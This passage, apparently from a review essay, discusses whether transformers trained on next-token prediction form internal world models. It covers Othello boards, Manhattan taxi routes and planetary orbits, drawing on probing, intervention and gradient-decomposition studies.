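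Findings like these suggest that Othello-GPT has no single general rule for flipping discs. Its knowledge of Othello's rules seems to consist of many special cases, which may cover common positions better than rare ones. Some researchers take this as a sign that it has a bag of heuristics instead of an algorithm, but that contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Any program that had to examine every square at once would need a separate check for each line of discs, so a list of its operations would look much like a list of local rules. Othello-GPT's local rules also produce a representation of the board, which the network then uses, so they are not an alternative to having one.

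### Boards with the same legal moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. Two boards can have different discs but exactly the same legal moves, and the ideal next-move prediction is then the same for both. If training rewards only prediction, there is no obvious reason why a network would learn to tell the two boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello moves. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned each network on many small sets of positions with made-up labels, to see which other positions it would treat alike. They scored how well the networks distinguished different boards, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative. The transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. All five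 kinds of network were worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. Training on moves seems to have caused at least some of the transformer's failure to tell boards apart, since a transformer that started the same tasks from random weights scored 0.843 over all pairs, compared with 0.624 for the trained one.

A second test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on an incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. In those cases, the network had recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves.

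The networks may still have kept other information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to say which colour had more discs on the board, its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. This task depends on every disc, including those that do not affect the next move. The merging test used only openings of up to ten moves, all built from the same set of moves in different orders, so the exact scores may not apply to whole games.

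The probes and the fine-tuning tests therefore both indicate that the network represents discs it does not need for the next move, though the fine-tuning tests suggest that it represents them less firmly. Neither explains why a network trained to predict the next move represents these discs.

### How later predictions affect earlier computations

Suppose an edge of the board has a disc in the corner, a disc of the player to move beside it, and then an empty square. Whatever the colour of the corner disc, the player cannot use this row to move to the empty square, because the disc next to that square is the player's own. But if the corner disc is the opponent's, the opponent can move there on the following turn and trap the middle disc. If the corner disc also has no effect along its column or diagonal, its colour is irrelevant to the player's move but may decide whether the opponent's move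 is legal.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless for the next token if a model can predict that token optimally without computing the feature. The corner disc's owner is such a feature. A transformer could work it out one turn later from the list of moves, so optimal prediction does not explain why Othello-GPT tracks it. Rofin and colleagues look for the explanation in the training gradient.

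Take one position i in a sequence and one layer, and let r be the residual-stream vector there. Training minimises the total loss L, which is the sum of the losses L₁, L₂ and so on for the predictions made at every position. A change in a weight can affect this total by three routes:

- In direct learning, it changes r, and r changes the prediction at position i.
- In pre-caching, it changes r, attention heads at later positions read the result, and their predictions change.
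- In circuit sharing, it changes predictions without going through r at all. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that training develops because it helps elsewhere will also take place at position i.

To separate the routes, Rofin and colleagues calculate each derivative twice. Let ∇Lⱼ be the derivative of the loss at position j with respect to all the weights. Let ∇Lⱼ* be the same derivative with r treated as a constant, so that it leaves out every effect that passes through r. Then

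direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = sum over all j other than i of (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*)

shared = sum over all j of ∇Lⱼ*

The direct part is the effect through r on the prediction at position i. The pre-cached part is the effect through r on all the other predictions, and only later positions contribute because r cannot affect earlier ones. The shared part is everything that bypasses r. The three parts sum exactly to the full gradient ∇L because the terms with asterisks cancel.

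A network with a single weight shows why this matters. Suppose the weight w produces a feature at two positions, h₁ = wx₁ and h₂ = wx₂, and the second position can also read h₁. The derivative of the total loss with respect to w is

(∂L₁/∂h₁)x₁ + (∂L₂/∂h₁)x₁ + (∂L₂/∂h₂)x₂

For position 1, these terms are the direct, pre-cached and shared parts. If the feature doesn't help the prediction at position 1, the direct term is zero. But suppose both inputs are 1 and the other two slopes are −2 and −3. The derivative is then −5, so gradient descent increases w, which strengthens the feature at position 1 too.

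### Two tasks with known solutions

Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on two small tasks with two-layer transformers. In the task they call Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten tokens come from whichever token was most frequent in the first part. A running record of the most frequent token is necessary for predicting the second part but doesn't help with the first, which is random. In Conditioned Majority, the second part comes from the tokens that most often followed the token A. The network can solve this task by marking each position right after an A and then counting the tokens at those positions.

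They trained networks with one or both of the indirect routes blocked. To block pre-caching, they used myopic training, which Wu, Morris and Levine introduced in 2024. In this method, later positions can still use the activity at earlier ones, but no gradient passes back from a later loss to that earlier activity. To block circuit sharing, they gave the network one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest.

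In both tasks, the features were easier to recover from the first part of the sequence when at least one of the two routes was open. In Majority, circuit sharing contributed most to the feature during the random part. Direct learning contributed most from the tenth token, where the network first needed the feature to predict the next token.

With or without the routes closed, the networks solved Majority, reaching at least 96% accuracy on the first token of the second part. In Conditioned Majority, accuracy was 99% to 100% with pre-caching and 76% without it. Marking the positions after an A helps only because a later layer uses the marks. The marks don't help predict the next token at those positions, so without pre-caching the network gets no training signal to make them. Blocking pre-caching can therefore prevent a network from learning a task that its architecture could perform.

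### Why the whole board appears

Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on 5 million random Othello games. They classed a disc in a given position as useful if switching its owner would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes recovered the useful discs better than the useless ones in every layer, and the gap widened in the deeper layers.

To find out where the two groups came from, they measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to the features that the probes had found. For a probe direction w, they defined

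mismatch = ½ × (w·r in the current network − w·r in the finished network)²

The influence of one part of the gradient is the rate at which its share of an update reduces this mismatch. Measuring it takes two training runs, since the probes need a finished network. The second run repeats the first exactly, with the same random seed and the same order of games, while the researchers add up the influence of each part. The totals had these 95% confidence intervals:

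| Part of the gradient | Discs that affect the next move | Discs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For discs that do not affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected from the definition of a useless feature. The other two influences are positive, so the network learns these discs anyway. Circuit sharing seems to account for most of this. A disc that is irrelevant on one turn may be crucial on another, and the same weights track it on both turns. The combined influence is clearly smaller than for useful discs, which fits the finding that probes recover useless discs less well.

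This could explain Vafa and colleagues' results. Boards with the same legal moves differ only in ways that do not affect the direct signal, so a network will represent those differences more weakly but not lose them altogether. The evidence comes from a single six-layer network trained with one random seed, and Rofin and colleagues were able to measure only the 16 central squares on every fourth move. The results also varied a good deal between stages of the game.

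Blocking pre-caching in Othello had a larger effect than expected from its modest influence in the table. Training became less stable, the network never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, and probes recovered much less of the board. This may be because tracking the board takes several steps, so an early layer may have to compute something useful only to a later layer at another position, as in Conditioned Majority.

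### Blocking pre-caching in children's stories

Rofin and colleagues repeated the experiment with language, using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained small transformers on passages of 64 tokens, ten times with pre-caching and ten times without. The average loss was 2.53 nats with pre-caching and 3.29 without. This means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token was about 8% with pre-caching and less than 4% without.

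Rofin and colleagues probed both kinds of network for 20 simple grammatical properties, such as whether a word was a noun or the subject of its sentence, and the probes did about equally well on both. Direct learning influenced these properties much more than pre-caching did, which makes sense because a word's grammatical role immediately restricts what can follow it.

Rofin and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more for one feature, at least in the middle layers. The feature was how far through the original story a token came, which the network had to infer because each passage started at a random point. Pre-caching began to influence this feature only partway through training, perhaps because the network first had to develop a circuit that used it. A single feature is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.76 nats, so most of what the networks lost without pre-caching remains unidentified.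 They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, but they measured the loss, not the quality of the stories.

### What the summed loss rewards

In ordinary training, the loss is a sum over the whole sequence, and a vector at one position can lower any later term in that sum. Training can therefore favor computing information at one position that helps with later predictions. The phrase "next-token prediction" describes each term correctly but obscures this effect. People who argue from the objective often reason that a network trained to predict the next token has no incentive to compute anything else, which would be right if each prediction had its own network and its own loss.

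The comparison with myopic training also shows that the loss formula alone does not determine what a network learns. Ordinary and myopic networks have the same architecture, training data and loss formula. They differ only in which derivatives the learning algorithm follows, and this was enough to change both what the networks represented and how well they predicted. Circuit sharing depends on using the same weights at every position, which is another choice that the objective leaves open.

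The summed loss still favours only information that affects at least one prediction. Two different orders of play can lead to the same board with the same player to move. From then on, both games have the same legal moves as long as the players make the same moves, so neither direct learning nor pre-caching trains the network to remember which order occurred.

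## Taxi routes in Manhattan and a map that output tests missed

Two taxis can reach the same corner of Manhattan by different streets. If they also have the same destination, every continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this fact to test transformers trained to predict taxi routes. The networks nearly always chose legal turns but did poorly on the test, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from having recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside one of these networks and found an accurate map.

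### Why a legal next turn proves little

Vafa and colleagues study deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. A taxi's state is its current intersection and its destination, and each turn leads to a new state. If a network allows exactly the right next tokens after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the right routes, but getting the next tokens almost right guarantees much less.

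Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that has no information about the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 can suggest an illegal move only when some column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the program suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages from the 1950s, points to a better test. It implies that for any two states that differ in what can follow them, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be many tokens long, so checking single tokens can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations in two ways:

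- The compression test uses two routes to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after one route, and the network passes if it gives every token in them a probability above 1% after the other route as well.
- The distinction test uses two different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the network also allows from only that state. Precision is the share of the distinctions the network makes that are correct.

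The Connect 4 program has a recall of zero, because it allows the same continuations from every position.

### What the outputs suggested

Vafa and colleagues placed real taxi pick-ups and drop-offs on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. They made three datasets from these trips, one with the shortest routes, one with "noisy" shortest routes calculated after random changes to street lengths, and one with random routes. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on each dataset to predict the next token.

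Each network's top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time on familiar kinds of route. The network trained on shortest routes found a shortest route for 97% of new trips. Linear probes recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

On the new tests, the network trained on random routes had a distinction recall of 1.00 but a compression score of 0.50. It could tell different states apart, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. The other two networks scored no more than 0.10 for compression and 0.24 for recall. When the test covered only the next token, the random-route network's compression score was 1.00.

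Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by each network. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even so, the map from the random-route network had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers that do not exist. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they took legal routes and changed directions at random, at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

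Detours also led the networks to produce more invalid routes. At each step, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had rated least likely. At a detour rate of 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-route network was much less affected, with 93% valid routes at a detour rate of 50% and 51% at 75%. In *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), an MIT article for the general public, Vafa describes accuracy falling from nearly 100% to 67% when 1% of streets close. That is close to the result for the shortest-route network, but a 1% detour rate made no difference to the random-route network.

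### An accurate map inside

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-route network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection v, they averaged the residual-stream vectors from training rides at moments when the taxi was there, and subtracted the overall average:

u(v) = average vector at v − average vector over all positions

To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they chose the intersection whose average vector was closest to the current one. In layer 18, this was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections.

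They then tested whether the network used these directions, with an intervention they call teleportation. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at X, they changed the vector h in layer 11 to

h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

If the network relies on these directions to track its location, the change should make it choose the move that leads from T to the destination. In 200 trial cases, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 0% when the vector was unchanged and 8% when the change used the directions of random intersections. Across all 24,877 suitable cases, the change worked more than half the time for 94% of the testable intersections.

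To test whether the network also represented the streets between intersections, Beckmann and colleagues trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict from the network's current vector which intersection a move in that direction would reach. They left out a quarter of the intersections as starting points during training so that the probes could not memorise where those streets led. At these held-out intersections, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, and accuracy fell to 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the training targets. In another test, they inserted the vector direction representing an intersection into the network and fed it a move. For 76.6% of streets, the correct next intersection became the most active of 4,516 candidates.

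The network chooses between legal moves using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in the residual stream in which the angle represents the direction of the destination. The angle was typically within about 18° of the true direction. When they set the angle to a direction they chose, the taxi went roughly that way. When they deleted the plane, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of trips that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Deleting a random plane made almost no difference.

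The network also keeps a running record of its position. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information at earlier tokens cut the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the information about earlier moves only reduced it to 99.0%. Keeping only the last six positions gave 91.7% accuracy, so the network mostly computes the current position from recent ones rather than retracing the whole route.

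### How a good map produced bad routes

The network stores its intersections in superposition. Their directions lie mostly in a small part of the residual stream, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is 48° from its nearest neighbour's, whereas directions that did not overlap would be 90° apart.

The overlap does no harm while the signal for the true intersection is strong. Suppose that signal has a strength of 400. Since the cosine of 48° is about 0.67, the nearest neighbour has a reading of about 267, and the true intersection leads by 133. If the signal halves, so does the lead, and less noise can put the wrong intersection ahead. The network may then choose a move that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the taxi's actual location.

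Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal weakens on rides unlike those in training. In the trips that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map, the destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in the training data. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These states made up 0.1% of all states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test, but they accounted for 57% of the test's illegal moves.

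Overlap explains some of the failures but not all. In about a quarter of the cases, the most active intersection was a wrong one whose direction overlapped with that of the true one. In another quarter, the true intersection was still the most active, but others were active enough to promote an illegal move. In 29%, the signal was so weak that the most active wrong intersection hardly overlapped with the true one. Most of the rest involved a feature that makes the network stop early. In each of the four groups, removing the noise from the position directions cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%.

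This account may also explain why the reconstructed map looked worse than one with random errors. A network that tracks its position incorrectly makes moves that suit some other intersection, which could add more misleading streets to the map than isolated errors do.

The network could fail the compression test even when it recognised the shared state. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the network's activity at the end of both routes indicated the same, correct intersection. The failures arose in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

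The test is also very strict. When the destination is distant, a typical continuation has about 85 tokens, so 30 continuations have about 2,550 tokens. If each token independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, only about 8% of pairs would pass. A network can also score well for the wrong reason, by giving the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in the training of a smaller network, the score reached 0.404 although fewer than 2% of rides avoided illegal moves.

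Finally, Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction to the network's activity after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the faulty rides. Success in the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. The rest of the network could evidently use a clear position signal well. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak signal in that layer cannot explain all the failures.

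### Places with the same legal moves

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have overlapping directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups according to which moves are legal there. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. They call this affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a place allows. Because of it, when the network mistakes one intersection for another, a move that is legal at the wrong one is often legal at the right one too. The network can then recover its true position from the recent past before it makes an illegal move.

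The grouping probably begins as an easy way to lower the loss. Beckmann and colleagues studied a smaller network as it trained on random routes. After 3,000 steps, it represented the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but they could reliably decode the identity of only 22% of intersections. By step 30,000, they could do so for 95%. A tendency to merge states with the same legal moves, which Vafa and others later reported in Othello networks, can therefore coexist with a detailed map.

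*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a similar combination in a simpler world. Small transformers learned to predict random walks on a grid that had to end at a set place after 20 steps. Position and time are enough to predict the rest of such a walk, but predicting only the next step requires less information. The transformers represented position and time just after the attention layer, but later in the network their activity mainly reflected the probabilities of the next step. Recurrent networks reached the same minimal loss without a separate stage representing position and time, so whether that stage appeared depended on the architecture as well as the objective.

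### The effect of the training data

Beckmann and colleagues applied their measurements to five networks. One also had next-latent prediction, an extra objective that trains a network to make its own next internal vector predictable. An intersection counts as "decoded well" if the researchers could identify it correctly in at least 90% of visits. The detour test forces the least likely legal turn 75% of the time.

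| Routes and objective | Layers × width | Intersections decoded well | Streets decoded | Rides without illegal moves | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, next token | 12 × 768 | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest, next token | 48 × 1,600 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random, next token | 48 × 1,600 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random, next token | 48 × 384 | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
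| Random, next token and next latent | 48 × 384 | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The cleanest test of how the training data matters compares the two largest networks, which have the same architecture and objective but were trained on different routes. The share of intersections decoded well was 17.1% with noisy shortest routes and 99.6% with random routes. Longer training cannot explain the difference, because the random-route network processed fewer tokens, about 4.7 billion compared with 8.4 billion. But the random dataset contained nearly three times as many distinct tokens, so greater quantity may have helped along with greater variety. The network trained on plain shortest routes is less informative because it was much smaller and had far less data.

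Variety in the training routes matters because a shortest route never circles a block or heads away from its destination. Many legal moves therefore hardly ever occur in the data, and the loss barely penalizes a network for not learning where they lead. A detour then puts the taxi on a kind of route absent from the training data. Next-token prediction was enough to make all these networks choose legal turns on familiar routes, but the data largely determined their internal maps and their response to detours.

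The size of the gap depends partly on how one reads the networks. In the shortest-route network, an ordinary linear probe identified the current intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averages that Beckmann and colleagues used, so much of the information was present. But the probe's directions worked less well for teleportation than the averages did. Even with the averages, teleportation succeeded in only 27% of cases, compared with at least 82% on the three random-route networks.

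The two Othello networks from the previous section show the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that the one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. With random detours on half the moves, the random-game network still produced legal games 99% of the time, while the championship network almost never did. In MIT's article, Vafa suggests that random games help because they include bad moves that champions would avoid.

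*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a related difference between GPT-2-sized networks trained on small grids. One network predicted random walks, and others wrote out shortest paths. The random-walk network could still complete loops of 4 to 12 steps when the researchers erased the activity at earlier direction tokens in layer 8 or later, so by that layer it had stored its position elsewhere. The shortest-path networks relied on those tokens through all twelve layers. But the comparison changes more than the data, because the shortest-path networks also had a different task, and their loss covered only the path they had to write.

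### Next-latent prediction

Next-latent prediction is the extra objective that Teoh and colleagues proposed to make a transformer summarise its history at each position. They add a small network that receives the transformer's final vector at one position, together with the token that comes next, and predicts the final vector at the following position. The loss becomes

total loss = next-token loss + α × error in the predicted vector + β × KL

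The KL term is the divergence between the next-token probabilities computed from the actual vector and those computed from the predicted one. In the taxi experiments, α was 1 and β was 0.1, and the small network made predictions up to eight steps ahead. The actual vector is a fixed target, which discourages the transformer from making its vectors uninformative so that they are easy to predict. After training, the small network is no longer needed.

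Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and next-vector predictions are both perfect, each final vector is a belief state. This is because the vector then gives the probabilities of the next token, and the vector and that token together give the next vector. Repeating these two steps generates the rest of the sequence without using the earlier tokens again. For a taxi, predicting the next vector amounts to knowing which intersection a move leads to, so one would expect training on next-vector prediction to improve the representation of streets in particular.

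The last two networks in the table have the same architecture, data and number of passes through the data, but only one was also trained on next-latent prediction. The street probes were 94.8% accurate on that network, compared with 81.9% on the other. It did worse when Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and a move instead. The correct next intersection was among its top five for 17.5% of streets, compared with 39.7% for the network without the extra objective. They trust the probes more, because scores on the insertion test also fell during ordinary training while other signs of a map improved. One possible reason is that the test supplies only one past position, whereas the network normally uses several.

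The effect on routes also depended on the test. Teoh and colleagues reported that success rose from 85% to 95% on routes with random detours at 75% of turns. Training on several future tokens matched that gain. Beckmann and colleagues found a rise of only one percentage point when the detours used the least likely turns instead of random ones.

The data made a much larger difference than the objective in these comparisons. But the networks with and without next-latent prediction had both learned from random routes, and nearly all their intersections were already easy to decode. No network in the table combined next-latent prediction with shortest routes, so it remains unknown whether a better objective could make up for less varied data.

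### What each account gets right

Vafa and colleagues define recovery by outputs, so a network has recovered the street map only if the routes it allows are exactly the legal ones. The random-route network fails that test regardless of what map it contains. But they also inferred from its outputs that its internal map was incoherent, and Beckmann and colleagues' interventions show that this inference was wrong. It is more plausible for the networks trained on shortest routes, because intersections and streets were much harder to find inside them.

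An impossible turn is equally useless to someone who needs directions whether the network has a bad map or has lost its place on a good one. The repair does not help them either, because it requires knowing the taxi's true position at every step. The distinction matters more to a developer, who would fix a faulty map by adding examples of the streets it gets wrong. Beckmann and colleagues instead suggest adding long rides that are still far from their destination, where the network most often loses its place.

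## Planetary orbits and the choice between Kepler's and Newton's models

A network that predicts taxi routes is either right or wrong about the streets, but a network that predicts planetary orbits could learn either of two quite different models that both predict well. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. A Keplerian predictor fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continues along it. Isaac Newton later explained orbits by a force, so a Newtonian predictor calculates the force on the planet from its current state and uses that force to predict where the planet will be one small time step later. Researchers have used orbits to test which of these models, if either, a transformer learns.

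### Two ways to continue an orbit

Put the Sun at the origin and the planet at (x, y), a distance r away. Every point on an elliptical orbit satisfies

r = p − e₁x − e₂y

where the constants p, e₁ and e₂ describe the size, shape and direction of the ellipse. Three past positions give three equations, which are normally enough to find the constants. The timing comes from another of Kepler's laws, which says that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The predictor measures the area swept in the last interval and moves the planet along the ellipse until the line has swept the same area again. This method doesn't mention force or mass.

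Newton's method starts from the acceleration that gravity causes:

acceleration = −GM × (x, y) / r³

Here M is the Sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose GM is 1, Δt is 0.2 and the planet moves in a circle at distance 1. If it was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), its acceleration is (−1, 0), and the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as its next position. The planet covered 0.2 radians of the circle in the last interval, so Kepler's method moves it another 0.2 radians, to (0.9801, 0.1987), which is exactly right. Smaller steps can make the error in Newton's method arbitrarily small.

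Unlike Kepler's method, Newton's gives the force, and it still works when several bodies pull strongly on one another and no fixed ellipse fits.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of one week or six months. They divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict which bin each coordinate of the next position would fall in.

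On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. A high figure is easy to reach because a planet moves little in a week, but the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

Training the transformer on these data did not favor Newton's method over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. Every path was therefore an ellipse, and a transformer that applied Kepler's model perfectly would have reached the minimum loss.

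### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested how a trained network generalizes when it learns a new task from very few examples. They used their inductive bias probe, which also produced the Othello result. The probe fine-tunes copies of the network on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state, then examines how each copy labels other inputs. Many labellings would fit so few examples, but if the network has learned the state, the copies' predictions should depend on it too.

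For a world with a finite number of states and yes-or-no labels, the probe has two measures:

- R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs in the same state receive the same label.
- D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is 1 minus the probability that two inputs in different states receive the same label.

R-IB and D-IB are both averages over many datasets and pairs of inputs. The Othello scores were D-IB values, and R-IB uses the same scale, on which 1 is perfect. A network that labelled everything "yes" would score perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB.

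Vafa and colleagues tried this on a simple world in which an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions. They trained five kinds of network, and each one's top prediction was always a legal move. Yet the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The networks had the same objective and data, so the difference in architecture changed how they extended what they had learned.

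An orbit's state is continuous and consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, and the labels in each dataset were a different weighted sum of these quantities. They compared the fine-tuned transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input. When the oracle's predictions for two inputs were similar, the transformer's should have been similar too, but often they were not. The transformer also sometimes gave similar predictions for very different states.

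### The search for a force law

They also tested for Newton's law directly by fine-tuning the transformer to predict the force on each planet of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the observations. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 systems with one planet each. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies. In the results below, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's:

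| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Only two of the five formulas contain the distance. When an oracle predicted the same forces from the true state, symbolic regression found the correct law every time.

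Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If no short formula describes that network's predictions, a search for one may well return a different poor fit for each sample. The variety of formulas is therefore weaker evidence than their failure to match Newton's law.

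The test also required predicting the force on a planet, which is proportional to the planet's mass. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, and no predictor could learn the mass from such paths. The oracle received the mass as an input, whereas the transformer could infer the scale of the force only from two labelled observations that Vafa and colleagues supplied for each test system.

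A further experiment largely avoids this problem by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies move noticeably, so their positions carry information about the masses. Symbolic regression on this transformer's force predictions gave m₁ / exp(r), which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

### Force inside the unaltered network

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but trained a linear probe on the network's activity without changing its weights. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's force predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true values and an average error of 24.5%. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05 and an error of 81.5%. A linear probe on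 the raw coordinates reached a correlation of only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing of those coordinates.

Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Such data could explain the failure on our solar system, but not the formulas in the table, because the star masses in that test varied up to tenfold.

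Their own evidence for Newton's law is also limited. The best of the seven candidate formulas they extracted from the probe was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

A probe also cannot show that the network uses the force to predict the next position. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) sets out four tests of whether a transformer uses a particular method. The method's intermediate quantities should be readable from the transformer's activity, better encoding of them should go with better predictions, they should account for most of the variance in some part of the activity, and changing them should change the output as the method predicts. Internò and colleagues' result passes the first test. The last is much harder to pass. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers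 to infer a slope w from examples of y = wx, changing the encoded slope had the full predicted effect in only four.

The fine-tuning and probe results are compatible. The network contained some information about force but did not build on it when learning a new task.

### Position tokens and the map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Vafa and colleagues' training setup. Bin numbers are arbitrary symbols to a transformer, like the numbers in modular addition, because each bin starts with an unrelated random vector. The network therefore has to infer the layout of space from the orbits.

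Liu and colleagues checked how well the network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned the order and spacing of the coordinate bins. They looked for a direction in the token vectors along which the bins lie in their true order and spacing. The best direction gave an R² of about 0.86 for each coordinate. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit projected onto these directions became four blurred clouds of points.

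To find out what determines the quality of this map, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points on sine waves. With D training tokens and a vocabulary of V bins, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Using ten times as many bins therefore multiplies the error by about 21, and offsetting that takes about 14 times as much data. Making the token vectors longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. The formula comes from vocabularies of 64 to 1,024 bins, and with 7,000 bins the gains from extra data slowed, so it cannot be used to calculate how much data the orbit network would have needed. Fewer bins would give a better map but coarser positions. With 128 bins, each would be about 0.8 AU wide.

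Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a network without a good map cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out forces. Their measurement covers only the token vectors at the input, and later layers can combine these in non-linear ways. The network's predictions were very accurate, so it must have had precise information about position in some form. Internò and colleagues could also read a rough value for the force from one of its later layers.

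### Continuous coordinates and noisy contexts

Liu and colleagues supplied the map instead of improving it. They gave a transformer the coordinates as numbers and trained it to output the next pair, so neighbouring positions were similar from the start.

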